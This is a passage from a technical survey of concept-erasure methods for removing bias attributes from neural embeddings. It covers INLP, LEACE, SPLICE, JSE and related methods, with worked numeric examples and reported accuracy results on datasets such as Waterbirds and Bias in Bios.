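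Other details make the result harder to interpret. In the main description, the probes separate faces by state, but in the technical one they separate "An Indian person" from "A Chinese person" or "A Pakistani person", which would remove nationality. Some reported reductions in a bias score exceed 100%, which is impossible because the score can't be negative. All three bias measures compare images with a prompt, so none tests whether a classifier can still predict the state.

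**RLACE.** *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* replaced the sequence of probes with a game between a projection P, which deletes k directions, and a linear classifier with weights θ:

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(aₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

RLACE alternates between several gradient steps on the classifier's parameters θ, which lower its loss, and several steps on the projection P, which raise it. INLP removes the direction the current probe uses, whereas RLACE searches for a projection that leaves even the best new classifier with a high loss.

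The average of two different projections is not a projection, which makes the search difficult. RLACE therefore allows all such averages during training. They form a convex set called the Fantope, which consists of symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. After training, an eigendecomposition turns the matrix into a projection that deletes k directions.

Mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL) both compute the projection directly. Mean projection removes the direction between the two class means, which makes the means equal. SAL removes the same direction when the attribute is binary and coded 0 or 1, because the covariance matrix it uses then has a single column, p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), and its only left singular vector is the difference in means scaled to length 1. For an attribute with more values, SAL guarantees guardedness only if it removes every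 left singular vector with a non-zero singular value.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared mean projection with INLP on word embeddings labelled masculine, feminine or neutral. Linear classifiers then predicted the labels at close to the chance rate of one in three, with 34.1% accuracy after mean projection and 34.9% after INLP. INLP did better on some tests of the remaining embedding. For example, its word similarities had a correlation of 0.489 with a set of human ratings, compared with 0.373 for mean projection. But adding random projections after mean projection produced the same improvements, so the improvements had little to do with removing gender.

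**LEACE.** Guardedness determines which vectors a projection must send to zero but leaves open where the other vectors go. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to minimise the average squared change in the embeddings. It first subtracts the overall mean μ and *whitens* the embeddings, which means transforming them so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. In the whitened space, it finds the part of each embedding that correlates with the attribute. It then reverses the whitening and subtracts that part from the original embedding:

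r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ of the embeddings, and W⁺ undoes it. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of W Cov(x, a). (If some directions have no variance, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.) For a binary attribute with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The vector Σ⁻¹δ points in the same direction as the weights of a least-squares probe. LEACE therefore uses the probe to determine how much to subtract and the difference in means to determine the direction. Mean projection uses the difference in means for both, and INLP uses the probe for both.

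### Six points by hand

Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates, and the data consist of three photographs with water backgrounds and three with land backgrounds.

| Background | x | One INLP step | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Water | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Water | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Land | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
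| Land | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Land | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Average squared change | | 1 | 3.3 | 2 |

The first coordinate separates the backgrounds perfectly, and the gap between the two sets is widest along it. A support vector machine therefore has weights proportional to (1, 0), and the INLP step sets the first coordinate to zero. The second coordinate still averages 1 for water and −1 for land. Its covariance with the background is ½ × ½ × 2 = 0.5, and its sign gives the right background for four of the six photographs. A second INLP step would set this coordinate to zero too, which would leave no information in the embeddings.

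The means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so mean projection removes the direction (1, 1). Both means move to (0, 0), and the covariance is zero after one step. The two sets also coincide point by point, though guardedness does not require this.

For LEACE, the covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 11/3), and δ = (2, 2). This gives Σ⁻¹δ = (2, 0), so the least-squares probe also uses only the first coordinate, x₁. The formula becomes r(x) = x − x₁(1, 1). LEACE moves the points to the same vertical line as the INLP step does, but diagonally, so that the two means coincide. This achieves guardedness with an average squared change of 2, compared with 3.3 for mean projection. The INLP step changes the points less but leaves the background predictable.

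An orthogonal projection moves each point the shortest distance to the line perpendicular to the difference in means, but guardedness does not require the points to end up on that line.

### When the size of the change matters

Belrose and colleagues compared INLP, RLACE and LEACE for removing gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. Only LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender with a small change to the embeddings, though RLACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE because it requires no gradient-based training.

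They also removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models with frozen weights. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Both methods guarantee guardedness, so the gap suggests that SAL destroyed more of the other information.

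Refitting the last layer can remove this difference. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that two projections that delete the same subspace give identical predictions after refitting without regularisation, provided the loss has a unique minimum. In the six-point example, the second coordinate after LEACE is always −2 times the first coordinate after mean projection, and a new classifier can offset that factor by rescaling its weights. Regularisation breaks the equivalence because it penalises large weights. The choice among guarded erasers, including those that protect task information, such as SPLICE, therefore matters mainly when the classifier is frozen or regularised.

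### What nonlinear classifiers can recover

Two groups can have the same mean on an axis but very different distributions. If land photographs lie at −1 and 1 and water photographs at −3 and 3, both means are 0, but squaring the coordinate separates the two backgrounds. Real embeddings can also retain nonlinear information about an attribute after projection. In the word-embedding experiments of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and 81.6% after mean projection.

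A two-class linear last layer cannot use such traces, but they matter when the projection comes earlier in the network or when the embeddings feed a nonlinear model. Belrose and colleagues also describe a case with more than two classes, where a second classifier applied to a linear classifier's softmax probabilities can recover information that an eraser had removed.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* extended RLACE's game to nonlinear features in 2022. A *kernel* is a similarity function that equals the dot product of two transformed inputs, so a linear method can use it without computing the transformation. Solving the game exactly would take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the method approximates the transformed space with 1,024 features and removes one direction there. It then trains a small network to map the original embeddings to versions without that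 direction.

Erasure with a kernel protected fairly well against a classifier that used the same kernel. Gender accuracy on word embeddings fell from above 99% to averages between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. The erasure did not protect against other nonlinear classifiers. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used.

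The nonlinear versions also did no better than the linear one on a test of how strongly male and female names are associated with scientific and artistic fields. The effect size fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) took a different approach and replaced INLP's linear probe with a neural network. If f(x) is the network's score for the attribute and ∇f its gradient with respect to the embedding, one update is

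x′ = x − f(x)∇f / ‖∇f‖²

This update moves x to a point where a local linear approximation of the network scores the two attribute values equally. If the probe is linear, the update is ordinary nullspace projection. The projection direction varies between embeddings when the probe is a neural network, so repeated updates need not remove one dimension each.

**Density matching.** Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, returned to a single orthogonal projection. Their method, LEOPARD, makes the whole distribution of projected embeddings, not just the mean, as similar as possible across attribute values. It measures the difference between distributions by the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between their mean embeddings after a kernel transformation. With a Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical.

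The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent finds the projection. Matching distributions this way leaves some strong linear traces of the attribute, so a second version of the method first applies an orthogonal variant of LEACE. The results below are for the second version. "Attribute accuracy" is the accuracy of a neural network trained to recover the attribute. All figures are percentages.

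| Data and attribute | Dimensions kept | Attribute accuracy | Chance | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings, gender | 125 | 100.0 → 51.8 | 50.0 | no task |
| Biographies, gender | 150 | 99.4 → 55.9 | 53.5 | profession: 80.0 → 65.5 |
| Biographies, gender | 50 | 99.4 → 54.1 | 53.5 | profession: 80.0 → 54.1 |
| Tweets, dialect as a proxy for race | 15 | 88.0 → 57.2 | 50.0 | sentiment: 75.8 → 70.2 |

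Nonlinear recovery can therefore fall close to chance, at least for the networks tested, but keeping only 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions on the biographies lowered profession accuracy by almost 26 points. Part of the accuracy loss comes from the restriction to projections. On the tweets, two neural-network erasers reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% while keeping sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, both better than LEOPARD's results. On the biographies, however, LEOPARD with 150 dimensions kept more profession accuracy than either of them and hid gender slightly better.

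Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering the attribute without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Guardedness and the worst group

Guardedness is defined by how well a classifier can predict the bias attribute, without reference to the task label, so guardedness alone does not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy. For example, replacing every embedding with zero guards every attribute perfectly, but any classifier must then assign all inputs to the same class, so its accuracy is 0% in every group from another class.

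Less drastic erasers can also leave gaps between groups. Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often their professions were correctly recognised from the biographies. LEACE lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and profession accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the guarded embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

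When the task label and the bias attribute correlate, guardedness can shift errors from minority groups to majority groups. He and colleagues derive this from the requirement that every linear score have the same average for both attribute values. Suppose 95% of the photographs with each background show the matching bird, and waterbirds score 1 point higher than landbirds on either background. If landbirds on land score 0 on average, waterbirds on land score 1, and the average over land photographs is 0.05. The average over water photographs must also be 0.05, so landbirds on water score −0.90 and waterbirds on water score 0.10.

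The two majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, are then only 0.1 points apart, while the minority groups are 1.9 points apart. With noisy scores, most mistakes would be in the majority groups. Fitting the eraser to data in which the two kinds of bird are equally common on both backgrounds removes the shift.

The same numbers show that guardedness over the whole dataset does not imply guardedness within a class. Among waterbirds alone, the score still differs by 0.9 between the two backgrounds. He and colleagues prove that when the label and attribute are correlated, both kinds of guardedness cannot hold unless the embeddings lose all linear information about the label.

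They observed this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment. After LEACE, the embeddings alone predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis did. But classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same happened with all four image networks they tested on CelebA.

He et al. therefore propose a version of LEACE that removes the covariance within each class and leaves the part of the attribute that the label itself predicts. Removing covariance within each class is closer to what worst-group accuracy requires, since groups differ by attribute within each class. But they evaluated the method by how well classifiers rank positive examples above negative ones, so its effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

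## Why can removing a bias damage the task?

When 95% of waterbirds appear over water, the bird type and the background predict each other well. An eraser that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the background must therefore also remove much of the information about the bird. A two-dimensional example shows how much is lost.

### An example with a 95% correlation

Let the task label y be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let the bias attribute a be 1 for water and −1 for land. Each value is equally common, and y equals a in 95% of the photographs. The embedding is

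x = y·t + a·s

where t and s are perpendicular unit vectors. The bird varies only along t and the background only along s, so deleting s would be ideal.

For the water photographs, a is 1 and y averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the mean embedding is s + 0.9t. For the land photographs, it is −(s + 0.9t). The pooled difference in means therefore points along s + 0.9t, 42 degrees from s. Projecting it out leaves a single axis, (t − 0.9s)/√1.81. On that axis, waterbirds on water lie at (1 − 0.9)/√1.81 = 0.074 and waterbirds on land at (1 + 0.9)/√1.81 = 1.41. Landbirds on land lie at −0.074 and landbirds on water at −1.41, so the bird signal is 19 times as strong in the minority groups as in the majority groups.

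Without noise, a threshold at zero would still classify every photograph correctly. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each coordinate and fit a least-squares classifier to each version of the embeddings:

| Embeddings | Majority groups | Minority groups | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6% | 80.8% | 98.7% |
| Pooled difference deleted | 55.9% | 99.8% | 58.1% |
| s deleted | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

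Deleting the pooled difference raises accuracy on the minority groups but lowers it to little better than chance on the majority groups, so worst-group accuracy falls from 80.8% to 55.9%.

The within-class difference avoids this. For waterbirds it is (t + s) − (t − s) = 2s, so removing that direction leaves the bird signal, y·t, intact. However, the attribute is not guarded, because a classifier can still use the bird signal to predict the background, with 95% accuracy in the noiseless case.

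For any eraser, guardedness and task accuracy conflict when y and a correlate in the data used to fit it. Guardedness gives every linear score the same average over water as over land, so the gap in average score between the two majority groups is 0.05/0.95, or one nineteenth, of the gap between the two minority groups. If the label and attribute agree in 90% of the photographs, the ratio is one to nine, and if they agree in half of them, the gaps are equal. Someone who needs to conceal the attribute has to accept the loss of accuracy, but improving worst-group accuracy does not require concealing it.

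### Probes also pick up the task

INLP deletes the weight vector of a probe rather than a difference in means. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a background probe may use features of the bird even when the background features alone separate water from land perfectly.

Suppose that task and bias features occupy separate coordinates, and that the bias probe maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. An ideal probe would use only the bias features. If the examples nearest its boundary follow the correlation between task and bias, giving the task features some weight moves those examples further from the boundary. The probe with the widest margin therefore uses both kinds of feature.

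Four points are enough to show the effect. In each pair below, the first coordinate encodes the bird and the second the background.

| Photograph | Before | After deleting the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Landbird on water | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

A background probe that uses only the second coordinate has a margin of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally raises the margin to 1.41, so training finds the equally weighted probe. Removing that probe's direction maps the two majority groups to the same point. A frozen classifier that uses only the first coordinate, the bird coordinate, classified all four photographs correctly before the projection, but now it can't distinguish the majority groups. Its output also now depends on the background, because the projection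 replaces the bird coordinate with half the difference between the bird and background coordinates.

According to the theorem, later INLP steps cannot undo this mixing. Each further step generally shrinks the embeddings, and enough steps can reduce them to zero.

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that had no bias to remove. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the bias attribute, froze it, and fitted INLP to data containing both values. A good removal method should have changed almost nothing. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the attribute, accuracy fell to chance at every correlation between label and attribute they tried. On two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60%. The classifiers avoided these drops only when label and attribute were uncorrelated.

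Practitioners sometimes stop INLP once task accuracy begins to drop, but this can leave the classifier more biased than the original. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the bias attribute. With 80% agreement between the two, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the step where accuracy dropped, which was more than before any projection.

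Kumar and colleagues recommend this clean-classifier test for any removal method, along with a *spuriousness score*:

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority groups, and A* is the minority accuracy of a classifier that doesn't use the bias. The score ψ can be small even when removing the bias damages the task. In the 95% example, deleting the pooled difference gives a minority accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 97.7% for the clean classifier, so ψ is only 0.02 even though majority accuracy is 55.9%. The score therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy on the majority groups.

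A probe's accuracy is also an unreliable test of whether removal has worked. When the label predicts the attribute, a probe can predict the attribute even after the bias has been fully removed from the embeddings. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network to produce embeddings that a probe cannot use to predict the attribute, also left some of the bias in place for this reason.

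### Estimating both subspaces together

Holstege and colleagues estimate the task and bias directions at the same time. Their method, joint subspace estimation (JSE), fits two logistic regressions to the same embeddings, one for the attribute and one for the label, and requires their weight vectors to be perpendicular:

minimise Σₙ [ℓ(aₙ, w_a·xₙ + b_a) + ℓ(yₙ, w_y·xₙ + b_y)] subject to w_a·w_y = 0

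The loss ℓ is cross-entropy. In the noisy version of the 95% example, the unconstrained weight vector w_a of the attribute classifier would tilt from s towards t, and the label classifier's w_y would tilt from t towards s. If the two vectors must stay perpendicular, rotating w_a towards t rotates w_y away from s. This rotation improves one classifier as much as it worsens the other, so w_a settles on s and w_y on t.

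Because each subspace may have several dimensions, JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops:

1. Fit the pair of classifiers to the current embeddings.
2. If w_y passes the tests for a task direction, project it out and go back to step 1.
3. Once w_y fails, test w_a. If it passes as a bias direction, add it to the bias subspace.
4. Return to the original embeddings, project out the bias subspace found so far, and start again. Stop when w_a fails.

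The inner loop removes the task directions before the algorithm accepts a bias direction. Finally, a new linear classifier is trained on the embeddings with the bias subspace removed.

Two statistical tests determine when the loops stop. A bias direction must predict the attribute better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the task label. A task direction must pass the same tests with label and attribute swapped. INLP uses only the first test, so it may delete a direction that encodes the bird and predicts the background only because the two are correlated.

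Each test compares two cross-entropy losses on validation data at the 5% significance level. If d̄_g is the mean difference in loss within group g, the test uses the average over the four groups,

d̄ = ¼ Σ_g d̄_g, with standard error ¼ √(Σ_g s_g²/n_g)

where s_g² is the variance of the differences in the group and n_g is its size. Equal weighting matters because of the correlation. In the noiseless 95% example, the coordinate along s identifies the background every time and the bird 95% of the time, so the two losses look similar on ordinary data. With the groups weighted equally, the same coordinate identifies the bird only half the time. On Waterbirds, replacing the equal weights with a simple average lowered accuracy when the correlation was strong. Users can also add an offset if one label is inherently harder to predict.

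Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with other erasers on data where the label and attribute were correlated to varying degrees. Their toy embeddings have 20 normally distributed coordinates, one of which determines the label and another the attribute. For MultiNLI, they reduced the labels to contradiction or no contradiction, and the attribute was whether the second sentence ended with two exclamation marks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent at the strongest correlation, which is a coefficient of 0.9 between the two coordinates for the toy data and 90% agreement between label and attribute for the other datasets. The test sets have no such correlation.

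| Data | No projection | INLP | RLACE | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 68.4 | 47.1 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
| Waterbirds | 72.4 | 71.8 | 57.4 | 61.1 | 87.8 |
| CelebA | 55.3 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 59.6 | 74.4 |
| MultiNLI | 49.7 | 48.1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 63.4 |

JSE beat every alternative by at least 11 points on the first three datasets. On Waterbirds, LEACE and RLACE did worse than no projection at all. The accuracies for each group show why:

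| Waterbirds group | No projection | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4 | 61.1 | 91.9 |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0 | 78.6 | 88.8 |
| Landbird on water | 77.5 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 95.4 | 89.6 |

LEACE moved the errors from the minority groups to the majority groups, as the 95% example predicts. In that example, LEACE leaves only the quantity y − 0.9a, in which the background counts almost as much as the bird but with the opposite sign. A classifier trained on this quantity treats water as evidence against a waterbird. Holstege and colleagues saw this reversal in heat maps of the image regions that influenced each decision. After INLP, one model used the water in a photograph of a waterbird to classify the bird as a landbird.

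The erasure methods perform similarly when the correlation is weak. With 50% agreement on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 87.3% and 87.6% for every method, and also without any projection.

JSE's weaker result was on text, where LEACE beat it by about four points at the strongest correlation and matched it at 80% agreement. JSE's accuracy was 94% and 88% in the majority groups but 74% and 63% in the minority groups, which suggests that it removed too little of the bias. LEACE showed the opposite pattern, with 69% and 68% in the majority groups and 92% and 90% in the minority groups. Their average accuracies were almost identical, at 79.9% and 79.8%. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT made the task and bias features overlap in the embedding, which would violate JSE's assumption that their subspaces are perpendicular.

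They also ran the clean-classifier test on MultiNLI, with a BERT model trained only on pairs without the exclamation marks. Every method except JSE reduced the model's accuracy. This result extends Kumar and colleagues' criticism of INLP to LEACE, which uses no iterated probe but still removes whatever correlates with the attribute.

JSE needs enough data to distinguish the subspaces. In the toy experiments, it did worse when the sample was small and the correlation was strong, because two perpendicular directions could then fit the training data well without being the true ones. INLP got worse as the sample grew, because more data made it easier to detect that the task feature predicted the attribute. When the true directions were 75 degrees apart, JSE lost a little accuracy but still did better than the other erasure methods.

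### Guardedness with the label's covariance preserved

JSE gives up guardedness to protect the task. SPLICE, the method introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keeps guardedness and looks for a projection P that meets two conditions:

P Cov(x, a) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

The left-hand condition is guardedness. The right-hand one preserves the covariance between the embeddings and the task label. Among all matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the embeddings least on average:

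P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW

As in LEACE, W whitens the embeddings and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span all directions perpendicular to the whitened attribute covariance, so multiplying by Uᵀ removes the attribute's direction. The columns of V span the whitened label covariance and all directions perpendicular to both covariances, and the factor V(UᵀV)⁻¹ maps what is left into that subspace. The result is an oblique projection, which exists only if the whitened label and attribute covariances share no direction.

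In the noiseless 95% example, every guarded eraser leaves one axis. The table shows how far from zero each kind of waterbird lies along that axis.

| Eraser | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 0.074 | 1.41 | 19 |
| LEACE | 0.10 | 1.90 | 19 |
| SPLICE | 0.71 | 13.45 | 19 |

SPLICE keeps the average waterbird embedding at t + 0.9s by mapping the 5% of waterbirds on land to ten times that vector, so those images supply half of the average. The stretching amplifies any noise in the embeddings along with the signal, so a classifier trained on the stretched axis has no advantage.

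The paper's equivalence theorem generalises this. If two projections P₁ and P₂ delete the same subspace, embeddings that coincide after one projection also coincide after the other, because they differ only within that subspace. P₁x therefore determines P₂x, and an invertible linear map connects the two sets of projected embeddings. For any weights on one set, some weights on the other give the same scores, so unregularised retraining ends with identical predictions and the 19 to 1 ratio in the worked example remains.

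The choice of eraser matters when the classifier is regularised, because using a faint signal requires large weights, which regularisation penalises. In the paper's experiment on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of short biographies, BERT distinguished professors from other people, with gender as the attribute. When label and attribute agreed in 90% of cases, LEACE kept 7% of the squared length of the label covariance and SAL kept 0.1%, while SPLICE keeps all of it by design. After regularised retraining, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than both at strong correlations. With very weak regularisation, the differences vanished, as the theorem predicts.

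SPLICE's advantage also disappeared on the full dataset, which has 28 professions and its natural mix of men and women. After retraining, accuracy was 81.5% with SAL and 81.6% with either LEACE or SPLICE. When the last layer stayed frozen, LEACE and SPLICE both reached 81.1%, compared with 78.4% for SAL and 81.3% without projection. The gap between men and women in how often the model recognised their profession fell from 14.2 points to 12.1 with LEACE and 12.4 with SPLICE. SPLICE's gains thus seem to depend on a stronger correlation with gender than most of these professions have.

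Language models are a more natural use for projection, since retraining their last layer is often impractical. The researchers tested three Llama models on *Winobias*, where the model must work out which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In half the sentences, the correct answer goes against a gender stereotype. In two of the three models, SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE and SAL, particularly on sentences that contradict the stereotype. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLICE to more layers. They suggest this may be because SPLICE preserves covariances with all 40 occupations at once.

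In a related test, models completed sentences such as "the plumber wanted that", and the researchers measured how strongly the choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotypes and on factual gender, as in "waitress". Each number is the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" when the occupation's stereotype or factual-gender score rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Influence | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
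|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | factual gender | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | factual gender | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers removed most of the stereotype's influence, and SPLICE kept the most factual information. But SPLICE still changed the influence of factual gender, which rose by more than half in Llama 2 and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.

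### The price of separating close directions

A linear map that deletes one direction and keeps a nearby one has to stretch something. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give the exact minimum. Let u be a unit vector to keep and v a unit vector to delete, with cosine ρ between them. If Pu = u and Pv = 0, then P must lengthen some input by a factor of at least

1/√(1 − ρ²)

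P maps u − ρv, the part of u perpendicular to v, to u. This increases its length from √(1 − ρ²) to 1, so P must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). This minimum is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9, and 7.1 at 0.99. Some map attains it unless u and v point in the same or opposite directions, in which case no linear map can keep u while removing v.

An orthogonal projection never lengthens anything, but it keeps only 1 − ρ² of the squared length of u, or 19% at ρ = 0.9. Accepting small errors does not help much. Samanta and colleagues show that if P may move u by up to δ, leave up to ε of v, and lengthen inputs by at most a factor K, then

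δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.9 and no lengthening at all (K = 1), the errors on the left must add up to at least 0.56.

The two covariances in the 95% example have a cosine of 0.994, so SPLICE must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 9.5, and the waterbirds on land are close to the worst case. The figures from *Bias in Bios* imply a larger factor. SAL, an orthogonal projection there, left only about 0.001 of the squared length of the label covariance, so the cosine was about 0.9995 and SPLICE must have stretched some direction by a factor of roughly 30. An error in the estimated covariances or an unusual input could grow by the same factor, which might explain some of the trouble in earlier layers of language models.

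Samanta and colleagues also tested the extreme case, in which features A and B are assigned to opposite directions. They trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them. Before removal, the mean squared error for A was 0.020. LEACE hid B from the network's output but raised A's error to 0.044, and deleting B's direction raised it to 0.046. They could suppress B's output without affecting A by training only the part of the network that produces it. However, the embedding still contained the information about B, and restoring one parameter made part of it visible again.

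### When removing exactly the right feature still hurts

The damage described so far comes from deleting part of the task signal. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, found that accuracy can fall even if the task features remain intact. They studied linear regression with fewer training examples than features, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and training selects the shortest.

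Suppose the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the bias feature is a = z₁ + αz₂. The bias feature adds no information, since z₁ and z₂ determine the target. The only training example has z = (1, 0), so a = 1 and y = 2. Without a, the minimum-norm solution predicts 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which is 0 in training. With a, the minimum-norm solution is z₁ + a, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The correct weight on z₂ is 2, so using the bias feature gives a better model whenever α is between 0 and 4.

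In general, write θ and β for the true weights of the target and the bias feature on z, and w for the weight the trained model gives the bias feature. Let Π project onto the directions that the training examples cover, let Σ be the second-moment matrix of z at test time, and define M = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π). Keeping the bias feature lowers the error exactly when w has the same sign as βᵀMθ and

|w| < 2|βᵀMθ| / βᵀMβ

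The matrix M describes how the test inputs vary in directions the training data never covered. The bias feature helps when it resembles the target in those directions and hurts otherwise. Different groups vary in different directions, so removing it can help one group and harm another. Balancing the data so that y and a are independent is not enough to determine whether removal helps, because the effect also depends on the other features.

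Khani and Liang checked this with real photographs by training small networks on 1,000 labelled CelebA images to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. Some networks also received a label for whether the person was wearing earrings. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings label | Without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
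| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

Removing the label raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points, a clear success by that measure, though it lowered accuracy by one point on average and by 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings. The result was harder to judge in toxic-comment classification, where hiding 17 identity terms lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. Among comments containing the word "gay", the classifier became 19 points more accurate on harmless ones but 40 points less accurate on toxic ones.

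These experiments remove an input rather than a direction of an embedding, but retraining a last layer can create the same conditions, with more features than training examples. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 coordinates, while a Waterbirds training set balanced to 56 photographs per group has 224 examples. More data should reduce the problem, because in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between models with and without the bias feature shrank as the training set grew.

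Unlabelled data can also help. In the self-training column, Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings label to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that label on the enlarged set. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept almost all of the gain for the worst group. On toxic comments, self-training recovered only about half the loss, reaching 89.6%. They attribute part of the remaining loss to comments that are toxic towards some groups but not others, and part to biased labels, such as a "toxic" label on a comment that merely called a user gay.

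## How can a language model name what to remove and what to strengthen?

Most of the methods described so far estimate bias directions from examples. CLIP and similar models embed images and text in the same space, so a direction can also come from the embedding of a phrase such as "water background". In 2023, Adila and colleagues used this to build RoboShot, which prompts a language model to describe how the classes differ, turns the answers into directions, and changes each image's embedding along those directions before zero-shot classification. The version they published at ICLR in 2024 added a variant with some training.

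The language model's answers are called *insights*. A harmful insight describes a misleading difference between the classes, and a helpful insight describes a genuine one. Here "harmful" and "helpful" refer to concepts, whereas in research on influence functions they refer to training examples.

### From an answer to a direction

For Waterbirds, RoboShot works as follows:

1. Ask the language model, "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" A typical pair of answers is "water background" and "land background". Ask separately for true characteristics, which might give "short beak" and "long beak".
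2. Embed the two phrases s₁ and s₂ of each pair with the model's text encoder g, subtract, and scale the result to length 1: v = (g(s₁) − g(s₂)) / ‖g(s₁) − g(s₂)‖.
3. Replace the harmful directions with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace, using a QR decomposition. Do the same for the helpful directions.
4. For each harmful direction v, replace the image embedding x with x − (v·x)v and rescale it to length 1.
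5. For each helpful direction u, replace x with x + (u·x)u.
6. Predict the class whose embedding has the larger dot product with the result.

The rescaling has no effect on the prediction, because it multiplies every class score by the same positive number. With the harmful vectors as the columns of V and the helpful ones as the columns of U, the result is therefore equivalent to

x̂ = (I + UUᵀ)(I − VVᵀ)x

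The right-hand factor is the usual orthogonal projection. The left-hand factor doubles the embedding's remaining component in the helpful subspace. Doubling is arbitrary. Adila and colleagues mention that the multiplier could be tuned, but they avoid this because it would require labelled data.

Swapping the two phrases of a pair reverses the sign of v but leaves (v·x)v unchanged, so the method works without information about which background goes with which bird. The same holds for the helpful directions, so strengthening doubles the beak signal already in the embedding, even if that signal is wrong, rather than pushing the image towards its correct class.

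The harmful and helpful vectors also aren't necessarily perpendicular to each other, because step 3 treats the two sets separately. When they aren't, strengthening can restore a little of what step 4 removed.

### A landbird over water

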